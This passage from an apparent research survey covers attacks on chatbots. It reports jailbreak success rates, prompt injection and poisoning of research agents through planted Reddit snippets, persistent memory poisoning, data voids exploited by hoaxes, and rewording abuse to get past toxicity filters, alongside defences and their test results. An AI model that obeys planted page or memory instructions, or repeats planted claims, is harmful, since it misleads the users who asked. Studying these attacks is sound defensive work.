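*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models against an uncensored attacker model that had access only to the text of their replies. The attacker worked from 7,826 harmful requests, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

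| How the attacker worked | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched among many rewordings, guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Kept rewriting one message after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not tested |
| Sent one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Used fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

An "attempt" in the first two rows can include many messages. The rewriting method, for instance, allowed 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, or up to 96 messages. Most successes came within the first one or two rounds, so later rounds helped the attacker little.

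Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable". That is fair for an attacker who will accept any harmful output, since the three models together produced 3,217 confirmed harmful responses. But an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request would fail more than nine times out of ten on average, even with the best method in the table. The totals depend heavily on the judges. One judge rated 66.5% of the 6,840 responses harmful, while another rated only 20.0% of the same responses harmful.

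Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, mainly because a single persuasive message worked on it 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may well have written more persuasive messages. But Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more easily swayed when a harmful request was made to seem legitimate, such as by calling it an academic exercise. In long conversations, it sometimes complied with requests it had already refused. So the newer attacker probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

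Protection varies even more between subjects than between models. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and outside testers hired by Anthropic made little progress against the cybersecurity ones. One firm spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model to fill in the missing steps. Another firm's automated attacker made 100 requests for harmful information and 100 for information with both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two requests, both in the second group.

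Franco also found success rates near zero for Fable 5.1 on several cybersecurity topics, but a single persuasive message succeeded 45.6% of the time on requests for help with psychological manipulation. A company's strongest filters cover the subjects it considers most dangerous, so someone who wants slanted, cruel or manipulative text usually has to get past only the model's own training.

OpenAI's published figure is also for cybersecurity. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its announcement doesn't include the number of attempts allowed per request, so these percentages are hard to compare with the other results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes jailbreaks as a persistent weakness of frontier models.

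These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Franco's comparison is a reason not to assume the newer model resists better.

### Does the user harm anyone else?

Weeks and colleagues object that the person who provokes the chatbot is the one who reads the reply. This holds for an insult in a private chat, where a user who works to make the chatbot swear wastes only their own time.

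The objection fails when other people can see the reply. In a group chat, a message that elicits a harmful reply without a backdoor can hurt everyone present, and the attacker doesn't need to poison any training data. Users on X prompt Grok in front of other people every day. How the message looks matters most in these settings. If an innocent question draws a slur, bystanders see an unprovoked attack by the chatbot, but if the user has been abusive for five turns, they can see that the user provoked it, and a moderator can remove the user's messages.

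Vulnerable users are a different case because a reply they asked for may harm them. A person in crisis who talks a chatbot out of its refusals is both the "attacker" and the victim, and the harm still matters even if it is called self-inflicted. Partly for this reason, Anthropic tests conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it found that the claude.ai system prompt made Fable 5.1 noticeably safer in them. A business that builds on the model without that prompt has to write its own instructions.

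Other people get bad replies without trying to. Si and colleagues argue that even a 1% rate of such replies is a serious problem for a chatbot with millions of users. That argument holds only if the test messages resemble what people really send. Their polite test conversations meet this condition, and two of the BlenderBots gave toxic replies in them 0.71% of the time. Messages modelled on 4chan posts are weaker evidence about ordinary users, even if each message looks harmless.

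A chatbot's output can harm its operator even when it harms no user. In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Luda was suspended over hateful and discriminatory remarks, as Tay had been earlier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 prompted US export controls that year, and that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". An operator has a reasonable defence if a screenshot leaves out 40 messages of coaxing and the operator can publish them, but not if a single polite question produced the output.

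A user may also want output to use on other people, who never prompted the chatbot themselves. Anthropic grades jailbreaks partly by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. By that standard, a single insult counts for almost nothing, because anyone can write one, but a thousand messages tailored to manipulate a thousand different people count for much more.

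## What can outsiders make a chatbot say through pages and saved memories?

Many chatbots search the web, open files or read a user's email before they answer. Whoever wrote those pages, files or emails can change the answer without training the model or sending the chatbot a message. The victim is the user who asked the question, who rarely looks at everything the chatbot read.

### From a question to an answer

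Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the best Mexican restaurant near Austin. The software around the model turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages, each with a short extract called a snippet. The software keeps the snippets, or fetches some of the pages and keeps the passages that best match the question, up to a length limit. It adds this text to the model's context, and the model writes its answer.

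*Deep-research agents* split a question into parts, run a series of searches and write a long report with citations, so a planted page can affect the agent's later searches as well as the report.

A stranger's Reddit comment reaches the model in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. Developers can put labels around the comment and train the model to respect them, but the labels are also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the comment as information rather than as instructions.

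An outsider can use a web page to manipulate a chatbot in two ways. One is indirect prompt injection, in which the model obeys an instruction on the page, such as to recommend a certain brand. The other is a false claim, such as that a bad restaurant is the best in town, which the model may repeat because the product is designed to summarise web pages. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not stop it from repeating false claims.

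### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

Even a very short false claim can work. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study, describes an attacker who wants research agents to recommend a particular product or business. Like anyone else, the attacker can comment on Reddit, edit Wikipedia and use a search engine, but doesn't know what users will ask or which searches the agent will run.

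Chatbot agents often retrieve the same few pages for different questions. Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product comparison questions. An attacker can find such a page by trying some likely questions, then add a sentence to it.

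The researchers' software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the end of one page's snippet, but only if the search engine had already returned that page. They posted nothing on the real web. The added words promoted something fictional, such as a restaurant, so a report could name it only because of the attack.

The chance of this is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

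The altered page came up in 60.6% of the agent Co-STORM's runs. The fictional product appeared in 50.6% of the reports from those runs, or 30.7% of all reports.

| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Product named, if retrieved | Product named, all reports | All reports, three pages altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
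| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The study's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51% of generated reports, but that range covers only runs in which the page came up. Across all reports, the rate was 22% to 37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page.

The attack's success varied by topic. When the altered page came up, the agents named a fictional roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Surrounding the planted text with more genuine text weakened the attack only somewhat. In one test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and three of the threads each ended with about 130 planted words. The planted words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the product.

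After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements said people were already trying this on them. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that such snippets can often manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. But the researchers tested the attack only on three agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, not on ChatGPT or Google's AI search. For OpenAI's and Google's commercial research agents, they could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports but only three of the 748 in OpenAI's. The attack therefore looks plausible against Gemini and harder against OpenAI's agent, although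 pages an agent doesn't cite can also influence it. The simulation also left out Reddit's moderators, who might delete a comment before any search engine indexed it.

### The president and the rabies

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary that falsely said Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that started in January and had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. In the story, Vice President JD Vance had bitten Trump, who believed the bite would give him superpowers. The group's members post absurd falsehoods, hoping AI systems will repeat them.

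A site called WKNA49 then presented the story as news. Tom's Guide calls it an official news channel, while Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, calls it a pseudo-site. DuckDuckGo's summary cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and the company fixed the result.

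Some accounts attribute this to a corrupted model. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) says DuckDuckGo's language model absorbed the information and regurgitated it. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), blames "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which.

The evidence suggests that the answer came from retrieval. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature looks for relevant web pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two. The summary linked to the fake article, which was less than three weeks old. DuckDuckGo also relies on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*), so it could hardly have corrected the answer by retraining them.

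The wording of the question probably helped produce the false summary. AdNews says the summary appeared when users asked whether the president was dead, but a screenshot shows someone asking when Trump died of rabies. Hardly any reliable page matches that question, because newspapers don't normally report that a death did not happen. A subject on which a search finds few reliable pages is called a *data void*, and a single fake article can fill it.

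The wider "poison AI" movement wants to corrupt the training of future models, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The rabies story is not evidence that it has succeeded. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. The satire is clear to someone reading the group's page, but DuckDuckGo's users saw the story without that context, in a two-line answer that cited a news site.

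### What did the Pravda network change?

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated these claims in 33% of their answers.

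Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but the headline refers to training data instead. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also states as fact that the network's articles end up in the training data of major chatbots, and it presents NewsGuard's figures as the result.

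A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found far less repetition of disinformation. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to UTS (2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that such references come from data voids, not from deliberate "grooming" of the models.

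Thirteen prompts is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and the two audits used different questions and took place several months apart. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. The people who spread the rabies story filled a void on purpose, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be looking for such gaps. The audit is good evidence that the 33% figure doesn't describe chatbots' answers about Russia in general, but weaker evidence about what the network's owners intend.

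Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's parameters. When a chatbot cites a Pravda site, it has retrieved that site. When it repeats a false claim without citing anything, the claim could have come from retrieval or training. One way to tell is to ask again with web search switched off. If the false answer disappears, retrieval was responsible. If it persists, the model probably learned it in training, provided that the claim predates the model's training cutoff and isn't something the model might guess.

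Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a column from October 2026, describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government to make chatbots' answers more favourable to Israel. The column repeats the confusion between reading a page and training on it, warning that whatever a chatbot reads online becomes part of its training data, where the sources can no longer be traced. That may happen to some pages later, but a chatbot can use a page the day it goes up, when readers can still check the citation.

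Who can repair the damage depends on whether Pravda articles reach users through search or are in the model's parameters. If they come through search, a company can drop the network's 150 sites from its results, and the next answer will be free of them. If they are in the parameters, dropping the sites has no effect, and the developer has to train the model further or clean the training data for the next model.

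### A note that outlasts the page

Some assistants keep a persistent memory of notes about the user's preferences, projects and habits, and the software adds relevant notes to the context of later conversations. If an outsider uses a web page to plant a false note, the model's parameters don't change, but the note can still affect later conversations after the page is gone.

| | Poisoned training | Poisoned retrieval | Poisoned memory |
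|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The model's parameters | The context of one conversation | Stored notes about a user |
| Who gets the altered answers | Potentially every user | Anyone whose question brings up the page | That user, in later conversations |
| What ends it | Further training or a new model | Removing the page from the results | Deleting the note |

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker can't see the assistant's saved notes and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker plants text meant to make the assistant save a false note, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. Months later, the assistant might suggest that brand when the user asks for help with a shopping list.

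For the attack to work, the assistant must save the note, the software must retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model must act on it. The researchers tested each step on six models. They used 500 combinations of documents and false notes about things such as a user's preferences and beliefs, and 200 more combinations with notes about actions the assistant should take.

When the models managed their own memory, they saved the false preferences and beliefs in 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of cases. The wording of the planted text was crucial, and the researchers had one language model write it and another criticise its failures over many rounds. A cruder version, which put the false note in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.5 4.2% of the time and never on Claude.

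If the later conversation was on a related subject, the software retrieved the note in at least 90% of cases, and the models then acted on it 42% to 85% of the time. On unrelated subjects, the software retrieved at most 8% of the notes. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false note but acted on only 42% of those it later saw, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer but acted on 69%. Multiplying the rates of saving, retrieving and acting gives about 40% for both models. When all three steps were measured together, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model.

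Notes about actions were harder to plant in some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them, and the overall success rate ranged from 3% to 66%. The way a product presents documents and memory to the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false notes in a set-up resembling Claude's or Gemini's.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the method carries over to real products, but 96% is not its general success rate.

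### How long does a planted note last?

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted notes through longer series of tasks. An assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with one of five memory systems, worked through office, travel, banking and messaging jobs. In the first session, one tool result, such as an email, contained a planted instruction, and everything after that was harmless.

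The assistant carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the wording to each system raised this to between 30% and 71%. The systems differed mostly in what they did after saving the instruction. Graphiti, which breaks text into facts and the links between them, stored the planted instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. A-MEM, which searches whole notes, retrieved it for 90% of later tasks.

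When the assistant acted on a planted note, the memory system sometimes saved a record of the action that also contained the note's instruction. Deleting the original note would then leave the instruction in memory.

An assistant that already knows its user well seems harder to attack. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, the planted instruction took effect in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with the system Letta. However, each run contained many tasks, so with another system, Memora, the instruction still took effect at least once in 45% of runs. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that several of its attacks kept high success rates after five harmless sessions.

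In another attack, MINJA, the attacker sends the assistant ordinary-looking messages instead of planting a page. This harms other people only if they share the assistant's memory with the attacker, as employees using one company assistant might. MINJA's creators reported planting a false record in the assistant's memory more than 95% of the time and changing its behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that they tested it largely in idealised conditions.

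Companies have begun to use memory poisoning as advertising. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one of these buttons opens the user's assistant with a prompt the company wrote. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and does not show how many assistants followed the instructions.

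### How the defences have done in tests

A developer can counter false claims on web pages by restricting which sources the chatbot uses. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, which stops any attack that depends on those sites. They conclude that this makes the reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't capture what first-hand accounts add to a report, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A block list like this would also have missed WKNA49, which had its own website. Ranking sources by reliability might keep the useful comments and push down new and obscure sites, but the researchers didn't test this.

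Two ways of detecting the planted text failed. One looked for odd wording, which had caught earlier attacks that used computer-generated gibberish. The promotional sentences were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so this filter would remove genuine comments first. The other compared whole reports. Because the attack had changed only a sentence or two, a report with the fictional product resembled its clean version more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. The researchers also calculated that having a model check every user-written snippet would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but they didn't measure how many planted sentences this would catch.

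One defence against planted instructions is to separate instructions from data. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped all outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted and told the model never to save notes from it. They also tried adding warnings to the system prompt, which a program had improved by testing them against attacks. The table shows how often each model still saved a false preference or belief. The adaptive attacker had access to the defended prompt when preparing the planted text.

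| Model | No defence | Tags | Tags, adaptive attacker | Warnings | Warnings, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

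Both defences, the tags and the warnings, stopped the attack completely on Claude and Gemini. On the other models, the better defence varied. The tags barely protected DeepSeek but worked well on Kimi, where the warnings failed against the adaptive attacker. A developer who tested the warnings only against the original attack would have thought all six models fairly safe. The warnings didn't stop the models from saving notes when users asked them to.

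Tags do little against a false claim in a search result, because the claim contains no instruction for the chatbot to ignore. They would probably also fail against the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the company's prompt arrives as if the user had typed it.

Asking the user before saving a note would also cover the buttons. The security company Forcepoint has proposed a version of this, described in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The software would record where each note came from, give a higher risk score to phrases like "from now on", and hold any note that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. TechRadar reports no test of the proposal, and Yang and colleagues left memory defences to future work. Whether users caught a false note would depend largely on what it said. Most people would notice a claim that they love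 a drink they have never tried, but someone who has just read a page about cancelled flights might well approve a note naming the airline's "official" booking service.

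## How well do toxicity filters hold against attackers who expect them?

An attacker with output control has to put the abuse in the responses $y$, so the obvious defence is for the developer to run a toxicity classifier over the training data and delete whatever it flags. This works well against an attacker who takes no precautions. An attacker who expects the filter can disguise the abuse, and the outcome then depends on how much of it the classifier still catches and what the developer does with the records it flags.

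### Where a classifier can go

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI Research, describes the main options for making chatbots safer. It mostly addresses offensive language that chatbots pick up from ordinary Reddit data, not deliberate poisoning.

The first option is to filter the data before training. A developer can drop a record if either the context or the response is toxic, or drop everything by an author whose posts are too often toxic (the researchers set the limit at 12%). The rule about authors could hurt a persistent attacker, because an account would lose all its abusive messages even if the classifier caught only one in five. But a model that has never seen abuse may still repeat a user's, since chatbots often copy their input.

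A developer can also filter replies. The classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft, and the software replaces a bad draft with a stock sentence or a change of subject. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. False alarms also spoil the conversation.

With *control codes*, the developer keeps all the training data. The classifier labels each training response as toxic or clean, and the developer adds the label to the context so the model learns to associate abuse with the toxic label. When the chatbot is in use, the software always supplies the clean label.

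All of these methods depend on the classifier. If the classifier misses an abusive reply, a training filter leaves the reply in the data, while control codes label it as an example of clean conversation for the model to learn from.

### Rewording the abuse

Weeks and colleagues tested these defences against their attacks on dialog-based learning, with 30% of conversations poisoned. They used both the training filter and the reply filter. The chatbot drafted 20 replies, and the reply filter discarded the toxic ones. If all 20 were toxic, the chatbot sent the least toxic one.

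The adaptive attacker had no access to the developer's classifier and used a public one from the company Unitary as a substitute. A program replaced words in the message with synonyms until Unitary's classifier no longer flagged it. If every version was flagged, the attacker sent the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Each cell in the table gives the response toxicity rate (RTR) for plain abuse, then for reworded abuse. The backdoor columns show replies to polite messages containing the trigger.

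| Defence | DD-BART, toxic inputs | DD-BART, backdoor | BlenderBot, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% / 56.80% | 89.62% / 61.56% | 40.06% / 33.78% | 99.50% / 96.86% |
| Training filter | 5.86% / 36.72% | 0.02% / 46.56% | 2.22% / 15.84% | 0.02% / 2.78% |
| Training filter using Perspective | 10.86% / 31.00% | 0.72% / 38.70% | 10.80% / 13.14% | 0.04% / 2.40% |
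| Training and reply filters | 5.42% / 18.24% | 0.00% / 13.38% | 1.02% / 13.68% | 0.00% / 0.16% |
| Control codes | 6.62% / 33.52% | 0.00% / 47.46% | 2.06% / 16.44% | 0.04% / 3.34% |

On DD-BART, the training filter cut the RTR on toxic inputs from 60.52% to 5.86%, but the reworded attack brought it back up to 36.72%. With the filter in place, DD-BART also gave toxic replies to 8.00% of polite messages after the reworded attack, compared with none after the plain one.

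Adding the reply filter made little difference against plain abuse, but it halved the RTR for reworded abuse, to 18.24%. The reworded messages had got past the classifier during training, but the chatbot's replies were evidently less well disguised.

The training filter stopped the plain backdoors almost completely. Weeks and colleagues explain that a filter only has to catch enough poisoned records to break the link between the trigger and the abuse. In the attack without a trigger, even a few toxic messages that the filter misses preserve some of the effect.

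The adaptive attack mostly failed to get a backdoor into BlenderBot past the training filter. With no filter, the trigger drew a toxic reply 96.86% of the time after rewording, but the training filter cut this to 2.78%. Only 16.5% of the reworded messages got past the developer's classifier. This backdoor used repetitive abuse, which BlenderBot learns most easily. The same kind of abuse did worse on DD-BART, where it worked 20.28% of the time against the training filter, compared with 46.56% for varied abuse. Repetition may therefore make a backdoor easier to plant but also easier to filter out. The researchers point out that a better rewording program might change this.

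The set-up favoured the training filter when the abuse was plain, because the researchers had already used the same classifier to build the toxic chatbot. The filter caught 96.67% of the attacker's messages to DD-BART, compared with 65.9% of toxic Wikipedia comments. The row for Perspective, an outside tool, is probably a better guide to what an ordinary developer could expect. For the reworded attacks, the researchers retrained the measuring classifier on disguised messages, so the two figures in each cell are not perfectly comparable.

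### A filter trained on the wrong kind of abuse

Attackers may not need to reword anything if they choose a kind of abuse the filter has not learned to recognise. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, its recall fell from 96.67% to 70.05% on the messages sent to DD-BART and from 95.76% to 59.76% on those sent to BlenderBot.

If a share $i$ of the replies in a dataset is toxic and the filter has recall $R$, the toxic replies that remain make up this share of the original data:

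$$i\,(1-R)$$

When 30% of replies are toxic, the toxic replies that get past the better filter equal about 1% of the original data (0.30 × 0.0333). Those that get past the filter trained on insults equal about 9% of the original data (0.30 × 0.2995). Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so if the filters remove no non-toxic replies, toxic replies make up about 1.4% and 11.4% of the data the model trains on, respectively.

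The researchers report only recall for this test. But without a filter, an attack on 10% of conversations had given DD-BART an RTR of 37.80% on toxic inputs, so training a filter on the wrong abuse could plausibly do as much harm as the rewording did.

Real conversations can differ from a filter's training data even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a safety classifier for BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. Most of the classifier's earlier training data came from paid crowdworkers and Wikipedia. After retraining on labelled conversations from the public, it was much better at judging such conversations and did about as well as before on the older tests.

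### The end of Perspective API

Many developers and researchers have relied on Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February.

Even before the closure, Perspective was risky to use as a filter. At the recommended threshold of 0.9, it caught only 17.3% of the toxic messages in the attacks by Weeks and colleagues. They lowered the threshold to 0.5 for their tests. Filtering a dataset with 30% toxic replies at 0.9 would have left in toxic replies equal to about 25% of the original data.

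*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. Perspective scored each text without the surrounding conversation and processed only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw also retrained it without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models changed.

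Some developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished model, so the grading missed the same abuse as the filter. The filter also removed harmless text, because Perspective flagged African-American English and writing about gay people too often. The filtered training data therefore contained less of both.

Hartmann and colleagues find no adequate replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard lets developers write their own definition of harm, but they seldom track versions of it. For now, the researchers recommend open-weight classifiers with fixed versions. This is sensible for measurement, but when a developer filters with a public classifier, attackers can practise on an exact copy.

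### Labelling bad examples instead of deleting them

*Inoculation prompting* is a present-day technique related to control codes, but it uses a plain-English instruction instead of a label. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, adding to every prompt an instruction to be mean or harassing. When tested without that instruction, the model was less abusive than one trained on the unaltered prompts and given only a safety instruction during testing. Four of the five wordings they tried had this effect.

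The instruction goes on every record, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to find the toxic ones, but still has to know what kind of bad behaviour to name in the instruction. When the Reddit data was clean, adding the instruction also made the model worse at following instructions in general.

Anthropic has already used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. But a user can bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction or something like it. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that users can't type. This largely prevented users from bringing back reckless advice about sports and finance, but not harassment. When asked for harassment, the three models trained with the token scored between 41 and 54 out of 100 for harassment, compared with about 25 after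 training with a version of the older method. In one model, both methods also left more harassment in ordinary replies than training with neither an instruction nor a token.

### Replacing the toxic replies

Deleting a toxic record removes an example of abuse but doesn't teach the model what to say instead. Optimus, a defence that Cheruvu and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the context and replaces the toxic reply. It is meant for developers who don't know what kind of toxicity their untrusted fine-tuning data contains, or how much.

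The first step uses LLaMA-2-Chat as a classifier. The software shows the model a conversation, asks whether it is safe to write the next turn, and flags the conversation if "no" is at least as probable as "yes". This step needs no labelled examples of abuse because it relies on the model's existing safety training.

In a test on general abuse, this refusal-based classifier caught 85.8% of toxic records and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 55.3% and Perspective 52.1%, and each wrongly flagged under 0.5% of clean records. The researchers also made a harder set of replies that agree with a toxic remark, express a prejudice or ignore a user's distress. Perspective caught only 19.65% of the replies that ignored distress, many of which presumably look harmless out of context.

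The second step replaces each flagged reply with either a stock apology or an empathetic answer that LLaMA-2-Chat writes for that context. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.

The third step applies DPO, with the replacement $y_h$ as the preferred response and the original toxic reply $y_t$ as the rejected one. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

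$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y_t \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$M_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from the end of the second step, so both fractions start at 1 and the quantity starts at log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the replacement becomes ten times as probable and the toxic reply becomes a tenth as probable, the quantity rises to about −0.22 with $\beta$ at 0.3, the value the researchers used. A larger $\beta$ keeps the chatbot closer to the frozen copy.

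The table shows the RTR on toxic contexts for LLaMA-2-Chat, the hardest of the three chatbots to protect, with replacements written for the context. An unprotected model had an RTR of 50.8% on general abuse and 59.6% on the harder set, compared with 8.8% and 13.1% for a model trained on clean data.

| Abuse and classifier | Delete flagged records | Replace replies | Replace replies, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
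| General, refusal-based | 28.2% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| General, OpenAI | 38.0% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| General, Perspective | 29.0% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Harder set, refusal-based | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Harder set, OpenAI | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Harder set, Perspective | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

Deleting records never lowered the RTR to that of a model trained on clean data. The full method did in every case except general abuse with OpenAI's classifier. Stock apologies worked better than tailored replies in five of the six cases, though they usually made the conversation slightly less coherent.

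Recall alone doesn't explain these results. On general abuse, Perspective missed more than three times as many toxic records as the refusal-based classifier, yet the RTR was almost the same after deleting the records flagged by either one. Perspective may have missed mainly milder abuse. That abuse may do less damage, or the classifier that measured the RTR may tend to miss it too.

Both parts of the repair matter. DPO without first adding the replacements to the fine-tuning data gave an RTR of 30.87% on the harder set, compared with 3.2% for the full method. Cheruvu and colleagues argue that DPO teaches the model a general preference for decent replies, which extends to kinds of abuse the classifier missed.

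With the protection, classifying 22,000 records, writing replacements and training took about four hours on two graphics processors, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. The chatbot also became slightly worse at predicting normal replies; its perplexity on the harder set rose from 5.46 with clean data to 6.11.

### When the classifier misses most of one kind of abuse

The study's main claim is that Optimus works even when the classifier's recall falls by up to 85%. In that test, the researchers cut recall to 15% for one of the three kinds of toxic reply in the harder set and left it unchanged for the other two.

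With recall at 15% for replies that ignored distress, the overall RTR was 9.8%, below the 13.1% for clean data. For prejudiced replies, the RTR was 13.6%, about the same as for clean data, but for replies that agreed with a toxic remark, the largest group, it was 46%. Even with recall at 45% for that group, the RTR was 28.3%.

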